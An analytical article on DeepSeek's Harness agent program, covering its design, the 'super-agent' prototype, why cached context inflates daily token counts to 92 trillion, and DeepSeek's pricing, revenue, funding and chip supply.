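Of the two older projects, DeepAgents has been shrinking while Pi has been growing. DeepAgents' developers dropped their general instructions for every model and removed the planning tool from the standard set. The code around Pi's small loop is now about 146,000 lines long, and much of it saves sessions, recovers from crashes and handles differences between models. Dai concludes that harnesses are doing less to guide the model and more to keep long runs going. This is plausible, since a better model needs less advice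 but its computer can still crash.

The convergence is weaker evidence for the design than it looks, because the teams could read each other's code. Harness even uses Pi's published package to connect to some model providers. Dai acknowledges this and doesn't claim that the three teams reached the design independently. The study also covers only three cases, which one person read with help from AI agents, and Harness got a less thorough reading than the other two. Dai drew the five features from DeepAgents and Pi, then checked Harness for them. So the study shows that DeepSeek adopted what had become common practice, but it can't show whether a different design would work better.

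None of the three keeps a record that an outsider could verify. Harness comes closest, because its log is detailed enough to reconstruct a run. But if a bank used that log to show a regulator what its agent had done, the regulator would have to trust that nobody had edited it. Dai expects harnesses to compete next on verifiable records, and discloses a research interest in the subject.

### From one session to a "super-agent"

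A session log holds the history of only one session, so someone with one session fixing a bug, another reviewing code and a third writing documentation has to remember what each log contains. The Harness team puts the limit at three to five active sessions per person, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel* (2026).

On October 31 the team published an article proposing a "super-agent" that keeps its context across sessions and works on several tasks at once. It also released code for a prototype. *DeepSeek Super-Agent takes coding work from GitHub and team chats* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek calls this a research prototype and "not an official DeepSeek product", and that it doesn't yet include all of the article's ideas. The prototype works on one GitHub project and can follow conversations in Feishu, a workplace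 chat app.

*DeepSeek又开源了！公布Super agent架构* (李, 2026) describes a design with two layers. A Router handles all conversation with people and assigns the work. Workers, each with a separate context, carry out the tasks and report back to the Router. The Router does so little of the work itself that it may not need a shell, and the team found a lighter model was often good enough for it. The Workers get the strongest model available.

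Suppose someone mentions in a group chat that a program's export button is broken, without addressing the agent. Ordinary code first checks whether the message comes from a chat the agent should follow, which filters out most messages with little computation. The Router's model then judges whether the message calls for action. If it does, the Router starts a Worker, which investigates the fault and proposes a fix on GitHub. Later messages in the same discussion go straight to that Worker. DeepSeek's internal version has fixed faults in this way without anyone asking. The public prototype acts only when someone asks or a team rule allows it, because the agent is meant to save people's attention and interrupting everyone would waste it.

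The Router can't keep the full history of every task in its context, so the system gives each message, discussion and Worker session an ID and stores the IDs of related items with it. If someone asks a week later what happened to the export button, the Router can follow these IDs from the chat to the Worker's session and then to the proposed fix, reading only what it needs. The system is also designed to run continuously. It stores the agent's state separately from the machine that does the computing, so work can continue when someone closes their laptop, and an external program called the Watchdog helps the agent recover from failures.

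A single Router could become a bottleneck, so the team combines messages that arrive while the model is busy into the next request. In its tests, this cut the model's time per decision from 6.4 seconds to 1.6. A much larger team might still need several Routers, and each would have less information about what the others were doing. The article offers no way to avoid this until someone solves the problem of shared memory.

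The super-agent finished half of its test tasks within 12.4 minutes and 95% within 15.7 minutes, so very few got stuck. 李 reports that this was clearly better than a single session that could start subagents (helper agents for parts of a task). The super-agent also used more tokens, but sending later messages straight to the Workers limited the increase. When the team turned that feature off, the Router made about 30% more decisions, and tokens read from the cache rose from 23.2 million to 31.8 million.

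The team ran these tests with artificial tasks in a simplified environment and considers the results preliminary. Real group chats are full of jokes, half-finished thoughts and complaints that nobody wants fixed, and an agent that misjudges them could quickly open many unwanted tasks.

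## How can 1.54 million users consume 92 trillion tokens a day?

Most of the 92 trillion tokens are text that the model had received at an earlier step. A harness resends the whole history of a task with every request, and DeepSeek's total almost certainly counts that history every time.

Dividing 92 trillion by 1.54 million gives 59.7 million tokens per user per day, or about 690 tokens per second over 24 hours. *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users* (Zhang, 2026) also gives a figure of roughly 60 million per day. If the user figure is a weekly average but the token total covers only November 4, the result is about 52 million, which is no easier to explain.

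The model can't be writing 60 million tokens a day for each user. After the release of V4.1 Flash, 爱范儿's *扒完DeepSeek最新论文，我发现了V4.1 Flash便宜大碗的秘密* (2026) collected speed measurements that users had posted. One showed the model writing about 217 tokens a second inside Harness, and others ranged from 420 to 507. At 217 tokens a second, writing 60 million would take more than three days. Even at 507, it would take 33 hours. Most models are much slower. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, measured an average of 78 tokens a second across Chinese model platforms in August, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026). One person can run several agents at once, but the average user is not running four of them around the clock.

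### The same history, again and again

The repeated history adds up quickly. Suppose a session starts with S tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and files, and each step adds k tokens of replies and tool results. The first request contains S tokens, the second S + k, the third S + 2k, and so on. After N steps the model has read

N·S + k·N(N−1)/2

tokens in total. Take S = 20,000 and k = 1,000, which means that each step adds about a page and a half of text:

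| Steps | Distinct tokens in the session | Tokens read in total | Total divided by distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | 245,000 | 8 |
| 50 | 70,000 | 2.2 million | 32 |
| 100 | 120,000 | 7.0 million | 58 |
| 300 | 320,000 | 50.9 million | 159 |
| 600 | 620,000 | 191.7 million | 309 |

A single session of 300 steps accounts for most of the 60 million tokens, although it contains only about 320,000 tokens of distinct text. The total is so much larger because of the N(N−1)/2 term in the formula, which also means that going from 300 steps to 600 doubles the work but nearly quadruples the tokens.

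One long session therefore uses far more tokens than several short ones. In three separate sessions of 100 steps, the model would read about 21 million tokens, less than half as many as in one session of 300. The saving is smaller in practice because Harness has to gather some of the same information again in each new session. Whenever Harness replaces old messages with a summary, the number of tokens read per step drops, then starts growing again.

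A large starting context also raises token use, even without many steps. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 为什么把缓存涨了 11 倍？* gives the example of an assistant that holds 500,000 tokens of a company's code. If a developer asks it fifty questions in a day, the model processes 25 million tokens, nearly all of them the same code.

Real sessions behave much as the formula describes. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 paper partly by DeepSeek researchers, reported measurements from agents working on programming tasks. The average task took 157 rounds, and the average context was 32,700 tokens, of which only 429 were new in each round. Multiplying the averages gives about 5.1 million tokens read per task, though this is approximate because long tasks also tend to have long contexts. The agents weren't running in Harness, which didn't exist yet, but the pattern isn't specific to one program.

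### How a cache hit works

Processing the same 300,000 tokens from scratch at every step would be enormously wasteful, and providers avoid most of it.

A model first processes the whole input, a phase called prefill, and then writes its reply one token at a time. During prefill, it calculates numbers called keys and values for each input token. When processing later tokens, the model uses the keys to find relevant earlier text and draws information from the matching values. A token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it. If step 41 begins with exactly the same text as step 40, the keys and values for that part will be the same, so the provider can save them and load them again. The saved numbers are called the KV cache (for "key" and "value"), and a cache hit is input whose keys and values the provider has already saved.

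Caching is on by default for all users of DeepSeek's API, according to *Context Caching*, part of the API's documentation. DeepSeek saves one cache at the end of the user's input and another at the end of the model's reply, and a later request gets a cache hit only if it begins with an entire saved stretch. An agent session meets this condition almost automatically because each request consists of the previous request, the model's reply and some new tool results, so only the tool results need fresh processing.

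Caching works less well for other uses. If someone asks one question about a financial report and then, in a new conversation, a different question about the same report, the second request misses the cache. DeepSeek's system then detects the beginning that the two requests share and saves it, so a third question about the report gets a hit. DeepSeek doesn't guarantee hits, and building a cache takes a few seconds.

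Because the match has to start at the beginning, a tiny change can make the model repeat a lot of processing. As 雷峰网 points out, a program that puts the current time at the top of its instructions changes the first line of every request, so the model has to process hundreds of thousands of tokens again. An extra space can do the same, as can inserting a tool result into the middle of the history instead of at the end. This is a good reason for a harness to add only to the end of its history, as Harness normally does. When it replaces old messages with a summary, the next request will miss the cache from that point on.

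The caches also have to be small enough to keep. DeepSeek designed V4.1 Flash around this problem, on the grounds that agents had made its workload heavy on input. The main part of the cache takes up 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what the previous Flash model needed. At that size, the 320,000-token session above would take up about 285 megabytes. The previous generation already kept its caches on disk to avoid repeated prefill, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek's deployment document now mentions a pool of solid-state drives holding about 100 pebibytes, or more than 110,000 terabytes. According to ITBear's *100PiB缓存池撑起低价Token AI推理成本账怎么算* (2026), DeepSeek keeps agents' caches for three days, so a task left on Friday can still reuse its cache on Monday morning.

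Cache hits save calculation, but the cached data still has to travel from the drives to the chips. Wu and colleagues found that this transfer, not the calculation, limited how many agents a system could serve, and that expensive processors sat idle until the old context arrived.

One documented case comes from Reasonix, an independent programming agent that works only with DeepSeek's models and is built to keep the start of each request unchanged. On May 1, 2026, one user sent 435 million input tokens, of which 99.82% were cache hits, so the model had to process only about 783,000 tokens for the first time. The bill was about $12, and would have been about $61 without caching. Reasonix's developers advertise this case on the project page, so it's presumably one of the best they could find. It shows how high the share of cache hits can get, and that one person can use seven times the Harness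 average without spending much.

### Does the 92 trillion include cached input?

DeepSeek gave the total in half a sentence, and neither 刘 nor Yicai Global reported which tokens it covers. But the alternative can be ruled out with some confidence.

The 92 trillion tokens very likely include cache hits. If they didn't, each user would be sending up to 60 million tokens of new material a day. At the 98.7% hit rate that Wu and colleagues measured, the total with cache hits would then be about 4.6 billion tokens per user and about 7,000 trillion for Harness as a whole. That is fourteen times CAICT's June estimate of about 500 trillion a day for all models in China combined, and five months of growth can't plausibly explain the difference.

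Including cached input is also the obvious way to count. Every reply from DeepSeek's API includes separate counts of the input tokens that hit the cache and those that missed. Anyone who adds up input and output will include both.

The storage figures fit this explanation too. At 890 bytes each, 92 trillion cached tokens amount to roughly 82,000 terabytes a day, or a little under one terabyte a second. According to ITBear, DeepSeek recommends storage servers with more than 600 terabytes of drives and a reading speed of at least 40 gigabytes a second. A pool of 100 pebibytes would need around 180 such servers, which could together deliver about seven terabytes a second. Harness would use perhaps an eighth of that on average. Demand is uneven, and DeepSeek has many other customers, but such a system could handle a load of this size.

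Wu and colleagues put typical hit rates for agents at 95% or more. At rates between 95% and 98.7%, about 0.8 to 3 million of the average Harness user's 60 million daily tokens would be new input. Even the low end is several novels' worth of text, but an agent easily takes in that much by opening files, searching the web and running tests that print long logs.

凤凰AI研究院's *六成用户自己造插件* (2026) treats the 60 million tokens per user per day as the first direct evidence of how much computing power agents need. Agents do need a lot, but the figure overstates how much, because a token loaded from a drive takes only a small fraction of the computation that a new one does.

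### Who uses 60 million tokens a day?

Repetition explains how one session can reach 50 million tokens, but not why the average user would use that many every day. At 5.1 million tokens per programming task, 60 million tokens a day is about twelve tasks. A busy programmer with several sessions open might do that many, but someone who only asks for a spreadsheet to be tidied up will not.

The average looks even higher against other estimates. 观察者网's *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026) estimates that an everyday chatbot question uses about 1,000 tokens, and a programming agent running all day uses up to 7 million. The average Harness user would be using more than eight times that upper figure. Probably 7 million is too low for today's agents, as the measurements above suggest, and a minority of heavy users also raise the Harness average.

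Scheduled tasks can use many tokens without the user noticing. In the example above, a run of 50 steps reads 2.2 million tokens. If a user schedules a run of that size every hour, for instance to check a shared folder, it uses about 53 million tokens a day.

Splitting work among subagents can save tokens. Each subagent has its own instructions and its own growing history. Suppose an agent has taken 100 steps and has 200 left. If it continues alone, it reads another 44 million tokens. If it hands the work to four subagents with 50 steps each, they read about 9 million in total, because none of them carries the long history of the others. But subagents often read the same files as each other. They also work at the same time, so a user gets the result sooner and can start the next job. Whether subagents raise or lower the daily total depends on what people do with the time they save.

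The mean is a poor guide to typical use when a few people use hundreds of times more than the rest. If one Harness user in ten matched the Reasonix user's 435 million tokens, that tenth would account for 67 trillion of the 92 trillion, and the other 90% would average 18 million. If about one in seven did, almost nothing would be left for anyone else. These shares are invented, but such heavy use is common in software that can run unattended, and the median Harness user could easily use a few million tokens a day or fewer.

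If DeepSeek counts API keys and not people, offices that share a key would push the average up further.

### How much of the repetition is necessary?

Two harnesses can use very different numbers of tokens to do the same job. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and traced the differences in cost to the instructions and tool descriptions sent with every step, the amount of history kept, and the number of steps the model took. A harness that sends very little per step may still use the most tokens if the model needs more steps. For some models the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much. Liu and Han also cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues in which one harness's token use nearly doubled over 35 successive releases, with no significant gain in results.

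An experiment on DeepSeek Harness suggests that a good part of its traffic is avoidable, at least on small jobs. In *HarnessMinusMinus*, an October 23 preprint from Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research Asia, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe that a harness calls the model after every tool result, even when the next action is already settled. For example, an agent that has just written a program will compile it and, if that works, run the tests. In their modified version of the harness, the model can specify these actions in advance, each with a condition. The harness saves them, runs the tests if the program compiles, and calls the model again if it doesn't.

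Jiang and colleagues tried this on 98 problems from HumanEval, a set of short exercises in which a model has to write one Python function:

| | Original Harness | Modified Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 70 of 98 (71.43%) | 84 of 98 (85.71%) |
| Tokens per problem | 96,280 | 11,620 |
| Requests to the model, all problems | 954 | 415 |

The number of tokens fell by 87.93%. The modified version solved 22 problems that the original had failed, and failed eight that the original had solved. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so the improvement in results is probably real.

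The figures for the original version illustrate repeated context. That version made nearly ten requests to write one short function, and EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Harness Raises Coding Test Success as Token Use Falls 87.93%* (2026) reports that it used 92,450 input tokens and 3,830 output tokens per problem. Each request therefore averaged about 9,500 input tokens, although the text of the exercise usually fits in a paragraph.

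The stored decisions account for only part of the saving. Jiang and colleagues also changed how the harness managed its context and how it ended a task. Of the 539 requests that disappeared, they could confirm only 147 as replaced by a stored action. The number of requests fell by a factor of 2.3, while the input in each fell by a factor of about 5.7, so shorter requests contributed more to the saving than fewer ones. Output rose from 3,830 tokens to 4,530.

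A separate experiment tested the new mechanism alone on 257 other short programming problems. Carrying out stored decisions reduced tokens by 18.62%, a useful saving but much smaller than 88%, and the agent solved four fewer problems.

The size of the gain also depended on the model. With MiMo-v2.6-pro, the original Harness solved 96.94% of the HumanEval problems and used 11,620 tokens on each, the same number the modified version had needed with the first model. The modification reduced MiMo-v2.6-pro's token use by 62% on HumanEval and by 18% on the other set of problems. The first model seems to have worked unusually badly with the original Harness, which left a lot of room for improvement.

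These results can't be applied directly to Harness's 92 trillion daily tokens. HumanEval exercises take minutes, while real projects take hours and bring more surprises, so the next action is less often known in advance. Jiang and colleagues also counted cached input tokens the same as uncached ones, so the saving in money would differ from the saving in tokens, and they didn't measure time or energy. Still, if DeepSeek trimmed what Harness sends with each request, daily token use could fall sharply without users getting less done.

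### How large is 92 trillion?

CCID, an institute of China's industry ministry, puts the country's use at more than 175 trillion tokens a day as of June 2026 (IT之家, *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至6月日均词元调用量超175万亿*, 2026). CAICT's figure for the same month is about 500 trillion. According to 观察者网, the totals differ because the lower one comes from official monitoring of core services, while the higher one covers a broader range of the industry.

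Mixing the two series can exaggerate growth. *从1000亿到500万亿* (李, 2026) reports that the daily total has grown about 5,000-fold since early 2024, when it was 100 billion. That earlier figure appears to belong to the narrower series, which had reached 140 trillion by March 2026. Within that series, the daily total grew about 1,750-fold from early 2024 to June.

On November 17, state television reported that the national total had passed 500 trillion, according to 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026). It called this the latest data, but the number matches CAICT's for June and may be a repeat of it.

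| What the total covers | Period | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| Harness users on the official API | November 4, 2026 | 92 trillion |
| China, core services (CCID) | June 2026 | over 175 trillion |
| China, wider scope (CAICT) | June 2026 | about 500 trillion |
| All models on OpenRouter | November 2–8, 2026 | 30 trillion |
| All models on OpenRouter | November 23–29, 2026 | 36 trillion |

Harness would account for 53% or 18% of these June totals for China, depending on the scope. Both percentages are too high because China's total has grown since then. CAICT found that it had nearly quadrupled in the six months to June. If it kept up that pace, the total would have been around 1,500 trillion tokens a day by early November, and Harness's share would be about 6%. Some Harness users also live outside China, so the program's traffic isn't strictly a share of the national total.

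OpenRouter gives programmers access to many companies' models through one account. In the week of DeepSeek's announcement it handled 210 trillion tokens, an average of 30 trillion a day, so Harness had about three times the traffic of the whole service. The two figures barely overlap, because DeepSeek's count leaves out anyone who reaches its models through a service like OpenRouter. *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* (宋, 2026) calculates from OpenRouter's data that the October version of V4.1 Flash alone had reached 100 trillion tokens a week there by the last week of November. Three weeks earlier it had been at 56 trillion. DeepSeek's models therefore process considerably more tokens than the Harness figure includes.

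The large companies publish totals only occasionally, and each counts something different. In October 2025 Google reported 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, or about 43 trillion a day, including the AI answers its search engine shows to people who didn't ask for them. OpenAI reported six billion tokens a minute on its API that month, about 8.6 trillion a day, not counting ChatGPT. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reported more than 50 trillion a day for its Doubao models in December 2025. Harness users now use more tokens a day than any of these companies reported. But those figures are about a year old, and the current ones are probably several times higher now that long-running agents have become common.

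## Who pays for the tokens, and what does DeepSeek gain?

People who use Harness with the official API pay for their own tokens. They top up a balance with DeepSeek, which deducts the price of each request, as its *Models & Pricing* explains. DeepSeek earns nothing from the program itself or from its popular chatbot app, which is free and has no advertising. 张 reports in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资* that almost all of the company's revenue comes from API charges for using its models.

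### What a job costs

DeepSeek charges least for cached input, more for new input and most for output. All three prices double during peak hours, which are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time on weekdays.

Take the earlier example of a fifty-step session that starts with 20,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 at each step. Suppose the model writes 250 of those 1,000 tokens and the rest are tool results. At V4.1 Flash's off-peak prices, the bill looks like this:

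| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 2,168,000 | $0.003 | $0.0065 |
| New input | 57,000 | $0.15 | $0.0085 |
| Output | 12,500 | $0.60 | $0.0075 |

The whole job costs a little over two cents, or about 11 cents with V4 Pro. Cached input is 97% of the tokens but only 29% of the bill. Its share of the bill grows with the length of the session, reaching roughly two thirds of about 23 cents at 300 steps. The price of cached input, a fraction of a cent per million tokens, therefore matters a good deal to DeepSeek's income from agents.

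### Prices since August

DeepSeek's prices fell sharply in the spring, rose even more sharply in August, and partly came down again in September. According to *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026), the company made a 75% discount on V4 permanent in May and set off a price war. By late June it was planning a peak-hour surcharge that would have raised V4 Pro's output price to $1.77 per million tokens, about twice the normal rate.

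DeepSeek announced a much larger increase on August 13, and V4 Pro's output now costs $3.96 at peak. The table gives off-peak prices in dollars per million tokens. The first two rows come from an older version of DeepSeek's product page, from when prices were the same at all hours.

| Model | In force | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash | Before August 17 | 0.0028 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
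| V4 Pro | Before August 17 | 0.003625 | 0.435 | 0.87 |
| V4 Flash | From August 17 | 0.007 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| V4 Pro | From August 17 | 0.022 | 0.66 | 1.98 |
| V4.1 Flash | From September 10 | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

News reports gave very different figures for the August price increase because they cited different models and types of token. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reported 1,100%, which is the rise in V4 Pro's peak price for cached input, from 0.025 yuan to 0.3 yuan. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reported a rise from $0.28 to $1.32, which matches V4 Flash's peak price for output. The off-peak price of uncached input rose by only about half. Costs rose most for long agent sessions on V4 Pro, since they consist mostly of cached input.

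In its change log, DeepSeek says it wanted to allocate its resources more sensibly and encourage users to move work to quieter hours. Wang Chao, the founder of a Chinese think tank, had expected prices to rise at least to the level of other Chinese models. He told 北京商报, in *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比”* (2026), that large-scale use might slow the service and that higher prices were one way to protect it.

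V4.1 Flash then replaced V4 Flash on September 10. Compared with the August list, cached input became 57% cheaper, new input 32% and output 9%. DeepSeek called the new rates a cut even though noze had found lower output prices on August 16, because those were the old rates, which expired that night. V4.1 Flash at peak also costs less than V4 Pro off-peak for every kind of token. DeepSeek attributes the lower prices to the new model's design, which needs an eighth of the disk space for its caches. Output still costs more than twice what it did on the day Harness came out.

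The V4 Pro prices come from DeepSeek's price list as of September 8. Yotta Labs confirmed the September prices for V4.1 Flash again in October.

### An estimate of daily revenue

At 92 trillion tokens a day, each cent in the average price per million tokens adds $920,000 to the daily total. Nobody outside DeepSeek can observe that average price, but it can be estimated from the share of tokens that are output, the share of input that comes from the cache, and the share of traffic that falls in peak hours.

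Output is probably a very small part of the total. It was about 4% in the HumanEval test of the original Harness, where the tasks were short, and it is 0.6% in the fifty-step example above. Wu and colleagues' measurements of agents suggest a range of 95% to 98.7% for the cache. Seven of the 24 hours in a working day are peak hours, and office workers presumably use Harness more during them.

| | Low case | High case |
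|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of all tokens | 0.5% | 2% |
| Cached share of input | 98.7% | 95% |
| Share of tokens used at peak | none | half |
| Daily revenue if all tokens go through V4.1 Flash | $0.73 million | $3.1 million |
| Daily revenue if all tokens go through V4 Pro | $3.7 million | $12.8 million |

The V4.1 Flash row is much closer to the truth. DeepSeek said in September that V4.1 Flash beat V4 Pro on performance, speed and cost in outside tests, so users have little reason to pay several times as much for the older model. Some will anyway, perhaps because they have tested their work on it. If a tenth of the tokens in the high case went through V4 Pro, revenue would be about $4 million a day.

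A reasonable range is therefore $0.7 million to $4 million a day at list prices, or roughly $265 million to $1.5 billion a year if every day were like November 4. The low end is a bit too low because some use must fall in peak hours, and it would be $0.94 million if traffic were spread evenly over a working day.

Even $4 million a day averages only about $2.60 per user, and the low case averages 47 cents. Most users probably pay less, since a few heavy users raise the average.

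At V4 Flash's August prices, the same tokens would have brought in an estimated $1.2 million to $4.2 million a day, so the September cut reduced income per token by between a quarter and two fifths. DeepSeek needed a lot of extra traffic to make up for that. Traffic did grow a lot in October, but there is no way to tell how much of the growth came from the cut.

Free use would lower all these figures. Under its billing rules, DeepSeek uses up the credit it has granted a customer before drawing on money the customer has paid in. If grants covered a fifth of the tokens, revenue would be a fifth lower. If new accounts come with free credit, the share could be larger during fast growth, because many users would still be spending it. DeepSeek also plans token grants for plugin authors, which would add to the token count without adding to revenue. The 92 trillion may also include tokens used by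 the company's own staff, who presumably don't pay.

### How the estimate compares with reported revenue

The $70 million often quoted for DeepSeek is the whole company's revenue from January to July 2026, before it released Harness to the public. According to The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*, revenue was about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), roughly ten times the total for all of 2025. That averages $333,000 a day, less than half the low estimate for Harness alone.

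This is less suspicious because DeepSeek's revenue had already grown sharply by September. On September 24, The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reported a revenue rate of $1 billion a year, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier. Annualized revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to twelve months, so DeepSeek had not yet earned $1 billion. The rate equals about $2.7 million a day, eight times the average for January to July.

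Much of the increase came from the August price rise. 张 cites The Information's report that the cost of using the API rose by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5, and that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, told investors the price rise hadn't driven customers away. The lower factor matches the change in off-peak output prices, and the higher one matches the change in peak output prices. Increases of that size could have doubled revenue without any growth in use.

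Harness can't have been the main source of the September rate. It had 271,000 daily users at the end of that month. If each used as many tokens as the average user in November, they would have brought in $130,000 to $710,000 a day, or 5 to 26% of the company's revenue. By November Harness could have added another $0.6 million to $3.3 million a day. Some of this would not be new revenue, because a programmer who used DeepSeek's models in OpenCode before moving to Harness was already paying DeepSeek.

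No later revenue figure seems to be public. If the estimate is roughly right, DeepSeek's annualized revenue in early November should have been well above $1 billion, unless business elsewhere shrank or free credit paid for much of the growth. A revenue figure for the last quarter would be a good test of whether all 1.54 million daily users pay.

DeepSeek makes a large profit on each token it sells. Its gross margin on API sales was 82.9% in the first seven months of the year, according to The Information, so serving a dollar's worth of requests cost about 17 cents. That margin predates the price rise and excludes the cost of training new models. More than 70% of DeepSeek's computing power goes into training, and less than 30% into running the models that customers pay for.

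### Money from investors

Even the high estimate is small compared with what investors have put in. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang led an earlier funding round himself, which secured his control of the company. For the second round, DeepSeek initially sought 50 billion yuan, about $7.5 billion, at a valuation of 500 billion yuan.

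The round was about twice as large in the end. Company records from November list an investment vehicle that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* puts the company's value after the round at about 615.5 billion yuan, or $91.7 billion. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed how much it raised, but 17.3% of that value is about 106 billion yuan, close to the reported final target of 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion. Yicai Global calls the round the largest venture financing for a Chinese AI firm.

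The internet company Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL contributed the most, about 9.6% of the round each. The state-owned operator China Mobile and an entity under the broker Citic Securities followed with about 7.7% each. China Telecom, the carmaker Geely, the appliance maker Midea and the phone maker Vivo also contributed.

At this valuation, investors paid about 92 times the September revenue rate, so they must expect either much higher sales or something more valuable than API sales. The money also means that DeepSeek doesn't need Harness to make a profit soon. That may change, since the company is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, and Yicai Global notes that attention has turned to whether it can deliver commercial results. Its Chinese rivals already have comparable revenue. 张 gives annualized figures of $1.8 billion for Z.ai and $800 million for MiniMax.

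### Which chips serve the traffic?

Selling 92 trillion tokens a day also takes chips, and US export controls limit which ones a Chinese company can get. This traffic needs less computation than its volume suggests, because V4.1 Flash uses only 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters to process each input token and 16 billion to write each output token.

Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use. With the shares assumed above, and counting only new input and output, Harness would need roughly 0.4 to 1.5 quintillion operations a second on average. If each chip managed 100 trillion useful operations a second, that would take 4,000 to 15,000 chips. The true number is higher, because this estimate leaves out the work of relating each new token to the long history before it, and because DeepSeek needs enough chips for the busiest hour. Even so, Harness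 probably needs tens of thousands of chips at most. In September DeepSeek invited companies that wanted to run V4.1 Flash on 2,000 chips and a storage cluster to get in touch, so it evidently knows how to build installations of this kind.

Chinese chips, made by Huawei, very likely serve some Harness users. In December DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). V4.1 Flash is probably the main model behind Harness, but DeepSeek's statement covers all of the model's traffic, and "substantial" could mean a tenth of the requests or most of them.

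Liang has also told investors that in internal tests, DeepSeek's smaller models ran smoothly on gaming graphics chips and handled most everyday tasks. These chips are easier to buy than the ones used for training. But V4.1 Flash is much too large for a single gaming card, so Harness users would need either a smaller model or many cards working together.

The newest US restriction, in effect since November 19, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres outside China that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before the rule took effect, a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in another country without importing any.

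The rule doesn't affect requests that DeepSeek serves from Huawei chips in China, but it could still affect Harness indirectly. If DeepSeek rents foreign chips for training and loses them, it will have to train more slowly or take chips away from paying customers. How much it rents abroad isn't known. The more of its traffic Huawei chips can carry, the more Nvidia chips DeepSeek could keep for training. The November 4 figures are from before the rule, so they can't show its effect. The first sign of a shortage might be a rise in peak prices, which DeepSeek already uses to move demand to quieter hours.

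### Why give the program away?

DeepSeek released Harness and announced its price rise on the same day, August 13. This suggests the simplest commercial explanation, that the free program creates customers for the paid models. Harness sends requests to DeepSeek by default, and people use far more tokens with an agent than with a chatbot. Distributing the program costs DeepSeek almost nothing, while each new user on the official API brings in high-margin revenue.

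However, DeepSeek didn't strictly need its own harness to sell tokens. The same August update made V4 Pro work with OpenAI's request format and added a script that sets up Codex to run on DeepSeek's models. In September the company named the programs WorkBuddy and OpenCode as official partners. It was already selling to people who preferred other harnesses, and it lets Harness users buy tokens from other companies. But a company that sells through a competitor's program can lose those customers whenever the competitor changes it. Other harnesses also did little for office workers who would never run a setup script, and these workers may be the customers DeepSeek gained in October.

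Liang told investors that increasing revenue wasn't a priority, and Jiang reports that he repeatedly described the goal as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later*, written when V3 was the current model, argued that DeepSeek had no interest in making money from users or in serving them large numbers of tokens. The claim about serving tokens no longer holds. The claim about making money is hard to reconcile with a twelvefold increase in the peak price of V4 Pro's cached input, though a company short of chips might raise prices just to reduce demand. Liang may well care most about research and still want customers to help pay for it.

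DeepSeek could also gain influence over how other companies build their software. If thousands of developers write plugins for Harness, other companies have a reason to support the same connections in their products. 凤凰网 took this view in November, in a headline that presented the plugins as DeepSeek's way to challenge Silicon Valley. DeepSeek already supports its competitors' standards in this way, since its API accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats so that programs written for them will work. The open licence limits the advantage, because a rival can copy Harness and run the same plugins with its own model as the default, and DeepSeek would earn nothing from that.

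The last possible gain is data for improving DeepSeek's models. Every request contains the session's history, so DeepSeek receives detailed records of real tasks, including failed attempts and corrections. An online profile of the company's model, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, says that DeepSeek trains on API data by default and that users have a right to opt out. This is thin evidence and doesn't establish that the company trains on Harness sessions. DeepSeek would receive similar records from any other harness connected to its API, so the data is a better reason to want API customers than to publish a harness.

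There is firmer evidence that DeepSeek needed Harness for its own work. When DeepSeek released the final version of V4 Flash on July 31, two weeks before outsiders could download Harness, it stated in the change log that it had run the public programming tests in Harness's minimal mode. A developer has to run a model in some harness to improve its work as an agent, and has to give others access to the same harness if they are to check the scores. By August DeepSeek had paid for much of the program, and publishing it cost little more.

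## What is the official plugin marketplace meant to do?

The official marketplace is meant to be a single place where authors publish plugins and users search for them. No report of its opening has turned up so far, and people still find plugins through a GitHub tag and unofficial catalogues.

### How people find and install plugins now

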